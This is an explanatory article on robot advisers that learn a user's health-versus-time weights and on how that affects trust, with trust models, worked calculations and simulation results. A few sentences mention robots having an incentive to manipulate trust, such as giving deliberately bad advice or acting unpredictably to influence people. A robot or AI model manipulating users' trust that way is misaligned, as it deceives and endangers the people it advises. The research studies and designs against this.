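# Robots that adapt to a person's values, and what this does to trust

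## What it means for a robot to adopt a person's values, and what trust is

Robots that work alongside people often have to trade one goal against another, such as safety against speed, and people disagree about the right balance. Some robots estimate the balance their user prefers from the user's choices, and then act on it. Researchers in human-robot interaction call the match between the robot's priorities and the user's "value alignment", and they have only recently begun to test whether it makes people trust a robot more.

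*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated search mission in which safety conflicts with speed. A soldier searches a town for threats, building by building. Before each building, a drone reports how likely a threat is, and a robot advises the soldier either to send for an armoured robot or to walk straight in. The armoured robot protects the soldier but takes time to arrive. Walking in without it is quicker, but the soldier gets hurt if there is a gunman inside. If the chance of a threat is one half, a cautious player wants the advice to wait for the armoured robot, while a player who cares mostly about time wants the advice to go in. The robot can therefore give one of them bad advice even if it is right about the chance of a threat.

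### Values as weights

A reward function scores outcomes for an agent, and the agent picks actions to raise its expected score. In the search mission, the score consists of two penalties, one for lost health and one for lost time. The reward weights set how much each penalty counts.

Suppose that an injury and the wait for the armoured robot each lose a player ten points before weighting, as in Bhat and colleagues' simulation. Suppose also that a cautious player gives health a weight of 0.8 and time 0.2, while a hurried player gives health 0.4 and time 0.6 (the players' weights are invented for illustration). If the cautious player walks in, she has a one-half chance of losing eight points, an average loss of four. She would lose only two by waiting, so she should wait. The hurried player would lose two points on average by walking in and six by waiting, so should walk in.

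A value profile describes what one person cares about and how much. In most of the experiments it is a set of reward weights. In the search mission a single number is enough, because the two weights always add up to one. University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024) gives a more everyday example, a rehabilitation robot that sets exercises for patients. Some patients accept more pain to recover quickly, while others prefer a slower and gentler recovery.

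This is a narrow sense of the word "values". A health weight of 0.8 doesn't describe the player's views on honesty or fairness, or on whether anyone should be searching the town at all. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, defines value alignment much more broadly, as an ongoing process of putting abstract values into practice in many contexts while balancing the ethical and political demands of different groups. It also notes that some authors mean only the coordination of objective functions, and most of the robot studies use this narrower sense. If people trust a robot that copies their weighting of health and time, that is weak evidence about how they would react to one that adopted their politics.

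### Three designs for the same robot

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a person's reward function from the choices they make. The robot reverses the calculation above, starting from observed actions and working out which weights would make them sensible. A player who calls for the armoured robot even when the drone reports little danger probably puts a high weight on health. People are inconsistent, so the method treats a high-scoring choice as likely, not certain. The Bayesian version, which the search-mission studies use, assigns a probability to every possible weight and updates those probabilities after each choice.

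A robot starts with only a prior, its belief about a person's weights before it has observed any of that person's choices. Bhat and Shi (2023) tried two kinds in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*. They built an informed prior from the choices of earlier players from the same population. Their uninformed prior treated every possible weight as equally likely, so its average guess for the health weight was 0.5.

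The robot also needs a way to plan, because its advice at one building affects what happens at the next. A Markov decision process, a standard way to describe such a problem, lists the situations that can arise, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads from one situation to another, and the reward at each step. It assumes that the present situation contains everything from the past that matters for the future. From this description the robot can compute the advice with the highest expected total reward. In the search mission, the situation is the person's level of trust, because trust affects whether the person will take later advice.

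*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) compares three designs that differ in where they use the estimated weights. Suppose the robot's own weights are 0.5 and 0.5. With those weights, walking into the example building loses 2.5 points and waiting loses 5, so the robot favours walking in. Counting only this building, the designs would advise as follows.

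| Design | Weights it attributes to the person | Weights it uses to choose advice | Advice to the cautious player | Advice to the hurried player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-learner | Its own | Its own, fixed | Go in | Go in |
| Non-adaptive learner | Estimated from the person's choices | Its own, fixed | Go in | Go in |
| Adaptive learner | Estimated from the person's choices | The estimated ones | Go in at first, later wait | Go in |

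The hurried player would notice no difference between the three. The cautious player's experience depends a lot on how fast the adaptive learner learns. When the chance of a threat is one half, it advises waiting only once its estimate of her health weight passes two thirds. If that estimate starts at one half, the robot will first give her some advice she dislikes.

The two fixed-weight designs look identical in the table, but Bhat and colleagues expected their advice to differ somewhat. Both plan ahead by predicting how the person will respond, and the non-adaptive learner should predict this better. For example, it could recommend the armour now because it calculates that sending the cautious player in unprotected would lose her trust and lead her to ignore later advice. The non-learner also keeps the wrong tally of when its advice succeeded or failed. If the cautious player follows its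 advice and gets shot, she counts that as a serious failure. The robot, with its equal weights, scores the injury and the delay as equally bad, so it records its advice as no worse than the alternative.

In all three designs, the robot only advises. Bhat and Shi point out that most earlier work on value alignment concerned robots that act while a person supervises and can step in. An automated car is closer to those robots, because its passenger does not approve each manoeuvre beforehand. A supervised robot with the wrong weights does the wrong thing straight away, and a distrustful supervisor stops it or takes over. An adviser with the wrong weights does harm only if the person follows its advice, so its designers need a model of when people follow advice and what they do otherwise. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated distrustful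 people who either ignore the advice and decide alone or do the opposite of what the robot recommends. The search-mission studies of 2023 and 2024 assume a version of the first behaviour. Results about trust in a robot that advises may not apply to one that acts, or vice versa.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) gives the usual definition of trust, which is a person's attitude that an agent, here the robot, will help achieve their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) takes this to imply that the person and the robot have aligned goals. That seems slightly too strong, because the fixed-weight robot helps the hurried player well even though its weights differ from his. But the standard in the definition is still the person's own goals, so a robot that detects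 every threat can deserve little trust from someone whose priorities it ignores.

Reliance is what the person does, such as following the advice. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs about a machine shape the attitude of trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they do not, as when an operator trusts a system but has no time to switch it on. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, whatever they think of the machine. As *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out, two people can make the same decision to rely on a system when one has high regard for it and the other has low regard. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites some experiments in which reported trust and behaviour diverged and others in which they were closely related.

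More trust is not always better. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the robot performs, and Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which put the benefits of automation at risk.

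Calibration is a relation between trust and capability, so a high average trust score cannot establish it, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) stresses. Researchers who test for calibration typically change how trustworthy a system is and measure how much people rely on it. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), they therefore measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the two concepts differ. When a robot adapts to a person's weights, its advice becomes better for that person, but its ability to assess threats does not improve. A higher trust score alone therefore cannot show whether the person has noticed the better fit or has started to overestimate how well the robot assesses threats.

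### How researchers measure trust

In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) counted thirty measures of trust in use and sorted them into self-report, behaviour and physiology. The search-mission studies use four, three of which are self-report.

After every building, the players move a slider between 0 and 100 to report how much they trust the robot's recommendations. The mission clock stops while they do this, and the screen shows the threat level, the robot's advice, their own choice and the outcome. Each mission has forty buildings, so the ratings track how trust rises and falls, though they measure it with only one question.

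After each mission, the players fill in Muir's trust questionnaire, which has nine questions in these studies. Kohn and colleagues describe the 1996 measure by Muir and Moray as having two items, so scores from questionnaires attributed to Muir are not always comparable between studies. Common versions include a question on how well the person can predict the system's behaviour from moment to moment, which matters for a robot that changes as it learns.

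The players also complete Lyons and Guznov's reliance-intentions scale, which measures how they would expect to treat the robot. The search-mission studies use six of its ten statements. *No Evidence for an Effect of the Smell of Hexanal on Trust* (2022) reproduces one of the statements, about wanting a good way to monitor the robot's decisions. A similar ten-item measure in *Trusting Robocop* (2019) includes "I would rely on the robot without hesitation." In Lee and See's chain, these answers are mostly intentions, which are one step closer to behaviour than trust is.

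The behavioural measure is agreement, the number of buildings at which the player does what the robot advised. The adaptive learner tries to recommend what the player would have chosen anyway, so agreement can go up even if the player never reads the advice. The slider and the questionnaires do not have this flaw, so they should carry more weight in a comparison of the three designs.

### Why adaptation might raise trust or lower it

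Bhat and Shi expected adaptation to help partly because people may see a robot that adjusts to them as responsive. Another, simpler mechanism is that if the robot learns the cautious player's weights, its advice will more often turn out well by her own standard, and people tend to trust advisers whose advice turns out well.

Adapting to a person's values could also make a robot less predictable. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) defines predictability, for a robot's movements, as whether someone who knows the task and the surroundings can anticipate them. A robot's advice can be unpredictable in the same way. Suppose the cautious player comes to two buildings with identical readings of one half. The robot tells her to go into the first but to wait at the second, because its estimate of her health weight has since passed two thirds, though nothing she can see has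 changed. The players in the 2024 study did not know which design they were working with, so they had no ready explanation for a switch like this.

There is some evidence that people mind when a robot is hard to predict. In *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), participants preferred a steady, reactive robot to one whose quick adaptation made it hard to predict, though that robot was adapting to explore, not to match anyone's values. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) found that changing a robot's predictability affected people's trust in its performance but had no significant effect on their moral trust in it. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) treats the link between predictable motion and trust as established, and looks for ways to limit the loss of trust when a robot behaves unpredictably on purpose to influence people.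 None of these papers studied a robot that learns a person's reward weights. Bhat and Shi did, and they offer lost predictability as a possible reason for one unexpected result, but they did not test that explanation.

This drawback may also be temporary. Once the adaptive learner's estimate settles near the cautious player's true weights, she can predict its advice by considering what she would do herself. This doesn't work with a robot whose fixed weights she doesn't know, although she may learn to predict its advice after enough buildings.

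## How the search-mission robot tracks trust and learns a person's weights

The robot adviser in the search mission has to estimate how much the player trusts it and how much weight the player gives to health compared with time, neither of which it can observe. It needs the player's weights to judge whether its last piece of advice raised or lowered trust. But it can't learn those weights from the player's choices without knowing how far the player was simply going along with its advice. Bhat, Lyons, Shi and Yang combine the two in what they call a trust-aware Markov decision process.

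In Bhat and colleagues' 2024 simulation, most of the drone's scan readings fall near 0.9 when a building contains a threat and near 0.1 when it doesn't. The robot also has some information that the player lacks about how common threats are across the town. Bhat and Shi point out that this makes the player and robot depend on each other. After each building, the player learns whether there was a threat and so can work out how the other choice would have turned out.

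### The reward

The reward at one building is

$$R = -w\,h - (1-w)\,c$$

where $h$ is the health lost, $c$ is the time lost, and $w$ is the health weight. As before, an injury and the wait for the armoured robot each cost 10.

The player and the robot each have their own $w$, and neither is more correct than the other. Most earlier work on trust-aware planning instead assumed that the person and the robot shared one known reward function. The examples below use the cautious player, with a health weight of 0.8, and a hurried player with a health weight of 0.3, which is slightly lower than in the earlier example.

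### Trust as a running tally

Trust runs from 0 to 1. The robot cannot know its exact value, so it describes trust at building $i$ with a Beta distribution, a standard probability distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

$$t_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i, \beta_i), \qquad \text{average trust} = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i + \beta_i}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a running total of good experiences with the robot and $\beta$ a running total of bad ones. Each time the robot gives advice, $\alpha$ rises by $v^s$ if the advice succeeds, and $\beta$ rises by $v^f$ if it fails. The two starting totals and the two step sizes therefore describe how one person's trust changes. The robot fits these four numbers to the ratings that the player gives on the slider.

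Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, chose this form because it matches three findings from earlier experiments. Trust depends heavily on its level a moment before, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes as people gain experience. They illustrate the model by adding 20 to $\alpha$ for a success and 50 to $\beta$ for a failure. With these steps, a player who starts with $\alpha = 30$ and $\beta = 20$ has an average trust of 0.6, which one success raises to 50/70, or 0.71, and one failure lowers to 30/100, or 0.30. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ had already reached 300 and 200, average trust would also be 0.6, but a success would raise it only to 0.62 and a failure would lower it only to 0.55.

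If the robot succeeds in a constant share $r$ of cases, the starting totals eventually stop mattering and average trust approaches

$$\frac{r\,v^s}{r\,v^s + (1-r)\,v^f}$$

With steps of 20 and 50, a robot that succeeds nine times out of ten ends up with trust of about 0.78, and one that succeeds seven times out of ten ends up with about 0.48. Trust in this model is therefore higher for the more successful robot, but in both cases it is lower than the robot's success rate.

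Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who monitored four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Its typical error (root mean square error) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, significantly lower than that of two older models. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, then used it in an early version of the search mission, with 45 people and 100 houses. The error was 0.127, or about 13 points on the slider, and varied considerably between people. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but an error of this size suggests that the model can follow the broad course of a player's trust better than it can predict a single rating. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) modified the approach to update the trust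 estimate during a task, using a continuous reward that the robot learns, whereas the older models update it only after a success or failure.

### What counts as a success

In the drone task, a success was a correct detection. Guo, Shi and Yang kept a similar standard in their 2021 simulation of a search mission, where advice succeeded if it matched what was inside the building. That standard ignores the player's values. The 2022 study replaced it with a comparison of rewards, and the later studies make the comparison with the player's own weights. Once everyone knows what was inside, the advice counts as a success if

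$$R_{\text{player}}(\text{advised action}) \geq R_{\text{player}}(\text{other action})$$

For the cautious player, this is the same as matching the threat. If the robot sends her in and there is a gunman, she loses eight points instead of the two she would have lost by waiting. If it makes her wait outside an empty building, she loses two points unnecessarily.

The hurried player, by contrast, loses at most three points by going in and always loses seven by waiting. Injury and delay are both set at ten points before weighting, so anyone whose health weight is below one half would rather take the injury than the delay. Advice to go in therefore always counts as a success for the hurried player, even when he gets shot, and advice to wait always counts as a failure, even when the armoured robot saves him from a gunman. This is a strong assumption about how people react, since a real player in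 a hurry might well trust the robot less after being shot on its advice. The 2022 study doesn't settle this, because its robot did not learn each person's weights.

In the model, this comparison is also the only way that values affect trust. The equations leave out the possibility that people trust a robot more because it seems responsive, or less because its advice has become hard to predict, so a simulation built on them cannot show either effect.

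The robot can lose trust by giving good advice, even when its weights match the player's exactly, because it chooses the action with the best average outcome and the player in the model judges the advice by what actually happens. Suppose the scan shows a 0.4 chance of a threat. The cautious player would lose 3.2 points on average by going in and 2 by waiting, so the robot is right to tell her to wait. But six times out of ten there is no threat, and she counts the advice as a failure.

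### When people follow advice

The next part of the model predicts what the player does with a recommendation. In 2023 Bhat and colleagues introduced a rule that they call the bounded rationality disuse model. People who distrust the robot ignore it ("disuse") and usually, but not always, pick the option that is better for them ("bounded rationality"). The chances of accepting and refusing the advice are

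$$P(\text{accept}) = t + (1-t)\,q, \qquad P(\text{refuse}) = (1-t)(1-q)$$

With probability $t$, the player does as the robot says out of trust. Otherwise the player makes an independent choice, and $q$ is the chance that this choice happens to agree with the advice:

$$q = \frac{e^{\kappa E_a}}{e^{\kappa E_a} + e^{\kappa E_b}}$$

$E_a$ is the average reward that the player expects from the advised action, based on the player's own weights, and $E_b$ is the same quantity for the other action. The rationality coefficient $\kappa$ sets how consistently the player picks the better option. At $\kappa = 0$ the player chooses at random, and as $\kappa$ grows the player becomes almost certain to pick the better option. The simulated players all have $\kappa = 1$.

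Older rules left out the player's weights. In the simpler disuse model that Guo and colleagues simulated, a person who ignores the robot puts on protective gear with a probability equal to the reported danger, regardless of how they value health and time. The 2022 study assumed that distrustful people do the opposite of what the robot says. Under either rule, people with different values would behave identically at the same level of trust, so a robot could learn nothing about their values by watching them. The new rule makes learning possible because independent choices depend on $w$.

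The new rule also let Bhat and colleagues simplify the robot's reward. Their 2022 robot received a bonus for gaining trust, which discouraged it from giving deliberately bad advice to players who tend to do the opposite of what it recommends. That strategy no longer works, because under the new rule recommending an action never makes the player less likely to take it. The researchers concluded that the robot needs no bonus as long as its values match the player's.

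The assumption that trust drives reliance has some support from a different task. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot collected objects while a person supervised it and could step in. Most participants were more likely to step in when their trust was low, particularly on complex tasks. The researchers estimated trust from behaviour alone, so a link between trust and behaviour was partly built in, but their estimates also tracked the trust participants reported. These results support the direction of the effect. They do not establish the search-mission rule's stronger assumption that trust equals the probability of deferring to the robot, so that a rating of 60 on the slider means the player defers 60% of the time.

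### Planning from the last building backwards

The robot chooses its advice by value iteration, a method that solves the last decision first and then works back to the present. At the last building there is no future to consider, so the robot picks the advice with the highest expected reward by its own weights. At each earlier building $i$, it calculates

$$Q_i(t,a) = E[R_{\text{robot}}] + \gamma\,E[V_{i+1}(t')]$$

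for each possible piece of advice $a$. The first term is the average reward at this building, allowing for the chance that the player ignores the advice. In the second term, $t'$ is the player's trust afterwards and $V_{i+1}(t')$ is the best total that the robot can expect from the remaining buildings at that level of trust. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The robot gives the advice with the larger $Q$, and that larger value becomes $V_i(t)$.

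An invented case with two buildings left shows what planning ahead can change. The robot is a non-adaptive learner with fixed weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and it has correctly estimated the cautious player's health weight at 0.8. Her trust is 0.6, and the totals and steps are the same as above. The scan gives a 0.9 chance of a threat at the first building, the robot expects a 0.5 chance at the second, and both buildings count equally. The losses in the table are calculated with the robot's own weights.

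| Advice at the first building | Expected loss there | Chance that she counts it as a success | Expected loss at the second building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go in | 4.70 | 0.1 | 3.95 | 8.65 |
| Wait | 5.00 | 0.9 | 3.22 | 8.22 |

If the robot considered only the first building, it would tell her to go in, as a non-learner would. Over both buildings, recommending the armoured robot first scores 0.43 points higher, which quantifies the difference Bhat and colleagues expected between the two fixed designs.

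### Learning from one choice

After every choice, the robot updates its belief about the health weight by Bayes' rule:

$$\text{new belief}(w) \propto P(\text{choice} \mid w, \text{advice}, t) \times \text{old belief}(w)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means the robot rescales the results so the probabilities add up to one. The probability of the choice comes from the rule for when people follow advice. The robot raises the probability of weights that would have made the player's choice likely and lowers the probability of the others.

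Suppose the scan gives a 0.9 chance of a threat, trust is 0.6, $\kappa$ is 1, and the robot advises going in without protection. An adaptive learner that starts with no information would give this advice even for such a dangerous building, because at its starting guess of 0.5, going in loses 4.5 points and waiting loses 5. The table compares how the two players would respond.

| | Hurried player ($w = 0.3$) | Cautious player ($w = 0.8$) |
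|---|---|---|
| Average loss from going in | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Average loss from waiting | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Chance of going in when deciding alone ($q$) | 0.987 | 0.0055 |
| Chance of accepting the advice ($0.6 + 0.4q$) | 0.995 | 0.602 |
| Chance of refusing it ($0.4(1-q)$) | 0.0054 | 0.398 |

A cautious player, with a weight of 0.8, would refuse this advice with probability 0.398, while a hurried player, with a weight of 0.3, would refuse with probability 0.0054. A refusal therefore favours 0.8 by about 74 to 1. Acceptance favours 0.3 by only about 1.65 to 1 (0.995 to 0.602), because a cautious player who trusts the robot would often go in too.

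The same thing happens when the robot considers every possible weight. If it starts by treating all weights as equally likely, one refusal moves its average guess from 0.50 to about 0.75, while one acceptance moves it only to about 0.44. At 0.75, considering only the current building, it would recommend the armoured robot whenever the chance of a threat exceeds about one third, so a single refusal can change most of its later advice.

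How much an acceptance reveals depends on trust. The next table repeats the calculation at other levels.

| Trust | Odds for 0.3 over 0.8 after an acceptance | Odds for 0.8 over 0.3 after a refusal | Chance that the cautious player refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 to 1 | 74 to 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 to 1 | 74 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 1.65 to 1 | 74 to 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 to 1 | 74 to 1 | 0.10 |

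The more a person trusts the robot, the less the robot learns about their values when they accept its advice. Refusals become rare but stay equally informative, because the factor $1-t$ appears in both players' chances of refusing and cancels out. At a trust of 0.9, the cautious player would follow this unwelcome advice about nine times out of ten, and the robot would take each acceptance as slight evidence that she is in a hurry.

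This makes misplaced trust partly self-sustaining. A distrustful player corrects the robot almost at once by ignoring its advice, but a trusting player may get hurt a few times before their trust falls and they start refusing. The robot learns fastest from the people its advice suits least, if they are willing to disagree. It learns slowly about the hurried player, who accepts everything, but that matters less because the advice already suits him.

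An error in the robot's estimate of trust affects acceptances and refusals differently. If the robot underestimates a player's trust, it will treat each acceptance as stronger evidence of the player's weights than it is, but it will interpret refusals the same way as before.

### What the model takes for granted

The 74 to 1 ratio depends on $\kappa$ as well as on the player's values. With $\kappa$ at 0.1, the same refusal would favour the cautious weight by only about 1.6 to 1. This causes no trouble in the simulation, because the simulated players follow the same rule that the robot uses to interpret them. Real people may be more erratic, or erratic in other ways. A robot that assumes too much consistency will infer too much from a slip or a moment of curiosity.

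The limit to two actions matters most for the trust model. With two, the robot can compare its advice with the only alternative. With five, it is unclear whether the player would judge the advice against the best of the other four or the one they would have picked themselves. Bhat and colleagues add that people may settle for an option that is good enough, in which case advice could succeed without being the best available. The rule for following advice extends easily to more actions, by adding terms to the denominator of $q$.

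Adding goals mainly adds computation. If the robot tracks weights in steps of 0.01, and the weights sum to one, it has 101 possible profiles to consider for two goals and 5,151 for three. Leaving a goal out is a worse problem. If a player refuses to send in the armoured robot because the mission is more exciting without it, the search-mission robot will infer that the player wants to save time.

The weights are set to sum to one for convenience, so a weight has meaning only relative to the units of loss. Guo and colleagues note that changing the units of health or time loss has the same effect as changing the weights. A health weight of 0.5 means indifference between an injury and a delay only because the simulation sets both losses at ten. In the experiments, the player loses five health points in an unprotected encounter and about 15 seconds when deploying the armoured robot, so the designers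 must first decide how many seconds a health point is worth. The fixed sum also treats everyone as caring equally about the outcome overall. A player who cares little about either goal may choose almost at random, and the robot can record this only as an odd balance between health and time.

The model also assumes that a person's weights stay constant throughout a mission, and its update gives an early choice as much influence as a recent one. But preferences in this task could easily shift, for instance towards more risk as time runs out. In the example above, cancelling one refusal takes nine acceptances at a trust of 0.6 and 42 at 0.9, and a mission has only 40 buildings. An adaptive robot would recover sooner than these figures suggest, because after a refusal it starts to recommend the armoured robot, which a player who is now in a hurry will probably turn down. Bhat told the University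 of Michigan in 2024 that the next step was to remove the assumption of constant weights.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust and Team*, used responses from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to learn how the reward function depends on the state of the mission. In simulation, a robot whose weights changed with the state achieved better trust and team performance than one with constant weights, especially when the mission passed through a wider range of states. The researchers chose the risk levels to bring out a difference, so the result shows that changing weights can matter, but it doesn't show how often they would. They describe the work as a starting point for a study with people.

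Finally, the robot uses the average of its belief, the posterior mean, as the player's health weight. If 0.3 and 0.8 are equally likely, it uses 0.55. This is sensible for advice at a single building, because the reward is linear in $w$, so the advice that is best at the average weight also has the highest average reward across all the weights the player might have. Averaging is more likely to distort the trust estimate, because whether an outcome counts as a success changes at a weight of one half. A robot using 0.55 records a clear failure when it sends the player in to meet a gunman, even though there is an even chance that the player counted this as a success.

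The average also doesn't show how uncertain the robot is. The robot plans for future changes in trust but not in its own estimate, so it never chooses advice in order to learn from the player's response. Bhat and Shi describe an alternative formulation, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the best plan can include such active learning. In the search mission, the robot would learn most by letting the player choose before seeing any advice, which corresponds to the zero-trust row in the table above. It can't do this because it must recommend one of the two actions at every building.

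## What the simulation found across the range of human values

In their 2024 simulation, Bhat and colleagues ran the search mission with computer-generated players. They varied the health weights of the player and the robot over their range and recorded the player's trust after the last building. This let them test pairings that would be hard to arrange with volunteers, such as a player who cares almost only about time and a robot that puts protecting health above almost everything else.

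The researchers also varied how dangerous the town was. Each building has the same probability of containing a gunman, called the threat probability, and the main comparisons use 0.3 and 0.7. The simulated players differ in how much they trust the robot at the start and how strongly they react to its successes and failures. The researchers took these settings from their 2022 experiment with people. Each rating a player gives is drawn at random from the player's current Beta distribution, so it contains some noise.

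### Four regions of trust

Trust at the end of the mission formed four regions, which correspond roughly to the four ways of pairing a cautious or risk-taking player with a cautious or risk-taking robot. Trust was high when both were cautious or both took risks, and could get very low when one was cautious and the other took risks. The gap in trust between matched and mismatched pairs was wider at a threat probability of 0.7 than at 0.3.

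Bhat and colleagues then picked a pair of weights from each region and varied only the threat probability. Mismatched players still trusted the robot when threats were rare, but lost trust as threats became common. They concluded that value alignment is necessary for trust only when the risk is high, and compared this with a claim by Parkhe and Stewart that trust itself is necessary only when possible losses exceed possible gains.

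### Why threats make a mismatch costly

The model's equations explain most of this pattern. The calculations below are not from the paper. They treat each building separately, so they leave out the robot's planning for later buildings.

Let $p$ be the chance of a threat and $w$ the robot's health weight. An injury and a delay each cost ten points before weighting, so the robot expects to lose $10pw$ if the player goes in and $10(1-w)$ if the player waits. Waiting is the better advice only if

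$$pw > 1-w, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad w > \frac{1}{1+p}$$

This tipping point is 0.91 when the chance of a threat is 0.1, 0.77 when it is 0.3, 0.59 when it is 0.7 and 0.53 when it is 0.9. It falls to 0.5 only when a threat is certain, so a robot with a weight of 0.5 never recommends the armoured robot, whatever the scan shows. Because the delay is certain and the injury is only possible, a robot that weights health and time equally gives the same advice as one that gives no weight to health.

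The tipping point is always one half for the player, who judges the advice afterwards by what was inside the building. Players above it want advice that matched the threat, and players below it always want to go in.

The table assumes that the scan reads exactly 0.9 at every building with a threat and 0.1 at every other building. It also assumes that a success and a failure move the player's running totals by the same amount, which reduces Guo and Yang's long-run trust formula to the share of advice that succeeds.

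| Player's health weight | Robot's health weight | Robot's advice | Where the advice succeeds | Long-run trust at threat 0.3 | Long-run trust at threat 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.53 | Always go in | Everywhere | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Below 0.5 | 0.53 to 0.91 | Wait if the scan reads 0.9 | Buildings without a threat | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Below 0.5 | Above 0.91 | Always wait | Nowhere | 0 | 0 |
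| Above 0.5 | Below 0.53 | Always go in | Buildings without a threat | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.53 to 0.91 | Wait if the scan reads 0.9 | Everywhere | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Above 0.5 | Above 0.91 | Always wait | Buildings with a threat | 0.3 | 0.7 |

This reproduces the four regions, except for the extremely cautious robots. A risk-taking robot sends the cautious player in to face gunmen, while a cautious robot makes the hurried player wait for protection he doesn't want. Both mistakes happen at the buildings that contain threats, so the share of bad advice equals the threat probability.

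Forty buildings are enough for trust to get close to these long-run values. A cautious player who starts with totals of 30 and 20, and adds 20 after either outcome, would end with trust of about 0.69 at the lower threat probability and 0.32 at the higher one.

The size of the difference between two weights is a poor guide to trust. A player with a weight of 0.45 would fully trust a robot at 0.05, because both prefer to go in every time. The same player would lose a lot of trust in a robot at 0.55, which is much closer to his own weight but recommends waiting whenever the scan reads 0.9. In Bhat and colleagues' model, a difference in values lowers trust only if it changes the robot's advice, although they write that not aligning values at all will certainly lead to a loss of trust.

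Assuming equal steps for success and failure is generous, since Guo and Yang found that failures moved most people's totals more than successes did. With their illustrative steps of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, the cautious player's long-run trust in a risk-taking robot would be 0.48 instead of 0.7 at the lower threat probability, and 0.15 instead of 0.3 at the higher one. Trust also falls gradually as threats become more common, so a mismatch does some harm even when threats are rare. For someone who reacts strongly to failures, a threat in three buildings out of ten is enough to seriously damage trust.

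Planning ahead probably softens these losses. A robot that expects to need a player's trust later may sometimes recommend what the player wants, even if its own weights favour the other action. In the two-building example, this led a robot with equal weights to recommend waiting. Bhat and colleagues noted in 2023 that their model of the player removes the incentive to manipulate trust only as long as the robot's values match the player's, so the simple arithmetic is least reliable for mismatched pairs. Planning ahead did not solve the problem, because mismatched robots in the simulation still lost trust at high threat.

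In these results, "risk" refers only to how often threats occur. The simulation never varies how much harm an injury does, and the trust model counts every failure equally, whether the bad advice led to a wasted wait or a gunshot wound. So a mismatched robot can keep a player's trust in a town where threats are rare but deadly, because most of its advice still turns out well. A real person might stop trusting it after one serious injury. The finding that alignment matters little at low risk may not hold for tasks where bad outcomes are rare but severe.

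### The adaptive robot against one fixed at one half

Bhat and colleagues next compared an adaptive robot with one whose health weight stayed at 0.5. The adaptive robot began by treating all weights as equally likely, so its first guess was also 0.5, and the two robots differed only in whether they learned.

For players with a health weight below one half, the simulation showed no clear difference between the robots at either threat probability. The fixed robot always tells these players to go in without protection, which is what they want, so the adaptive robot can't improve on its advice. For players with a health weight above one half, the fixed robot lost trust by giving risky advice, while the adaptive robot learned that they wanted protection and kept their trust.

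A second comparison used two players, with health weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and varied the threat probability. The player with the 0.3 weight trusted both robots equally. The player with the 0.7 weight trusted the adaptive robot much more than the fixed one at every threat level, and lost trust in the fixed robot as threats became more common.

The adaptive robot does well because it can learn from very few mistakes. Suppose the player at 0.7 has a trust of 0.6 and the robot recommends going into a building where the scan reads 0.9. The player refuses with probability of about 0.39, and a single refusal is usually enough to make the robot recommend protection at the next dangerous building. On average, the robot would give this bad advice two or three times before the first refusal corrected it. In a mission with 40 buildings and a threat probability of 0.7, the fixed robot would give it about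 28 times.

Learning could also backfire for a player just below one half. A player at 0.45 only slightly prefers entering a dangerous building to waiting, so when deciding alone he will wait about one time in five. If he rejects the robot's advice and waits early in the mission, the robot's estimate could jump to about 0.75. It would then recommend waiting at dangerous buildings, which he counts as a failure each time, whereas the fixed robot would still have suited him. The simulation showed no clear harm from this, perhaps because such refusals are uncommon and later choices correct the estimate.

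### Matching values and low trust

In one set of runs, the player and the robot were both extremely risk-averse. Trust was generally very low even though their weights matched. Bhat and colleagues attribute this to the robot planning on average outcomes while the player judges by actual outcomes.

Suppose the player and the robot both have a health weight of 0.95, and they come to ten buildings that each have a one-in-ten chance of a threat. If the player goes into all ten without protection, she can expect one injury and lose 9.5 points. If she waits every time, she loses half a point at each building, or five in total. By her own values, then, the robot is right to recommend waiting at all ten. But nine of the buildings will probably have no threat, and she will count the robot's advice as a failure at those nine, because she could have gone in safely and saved time, and as a success only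 at the tenth.

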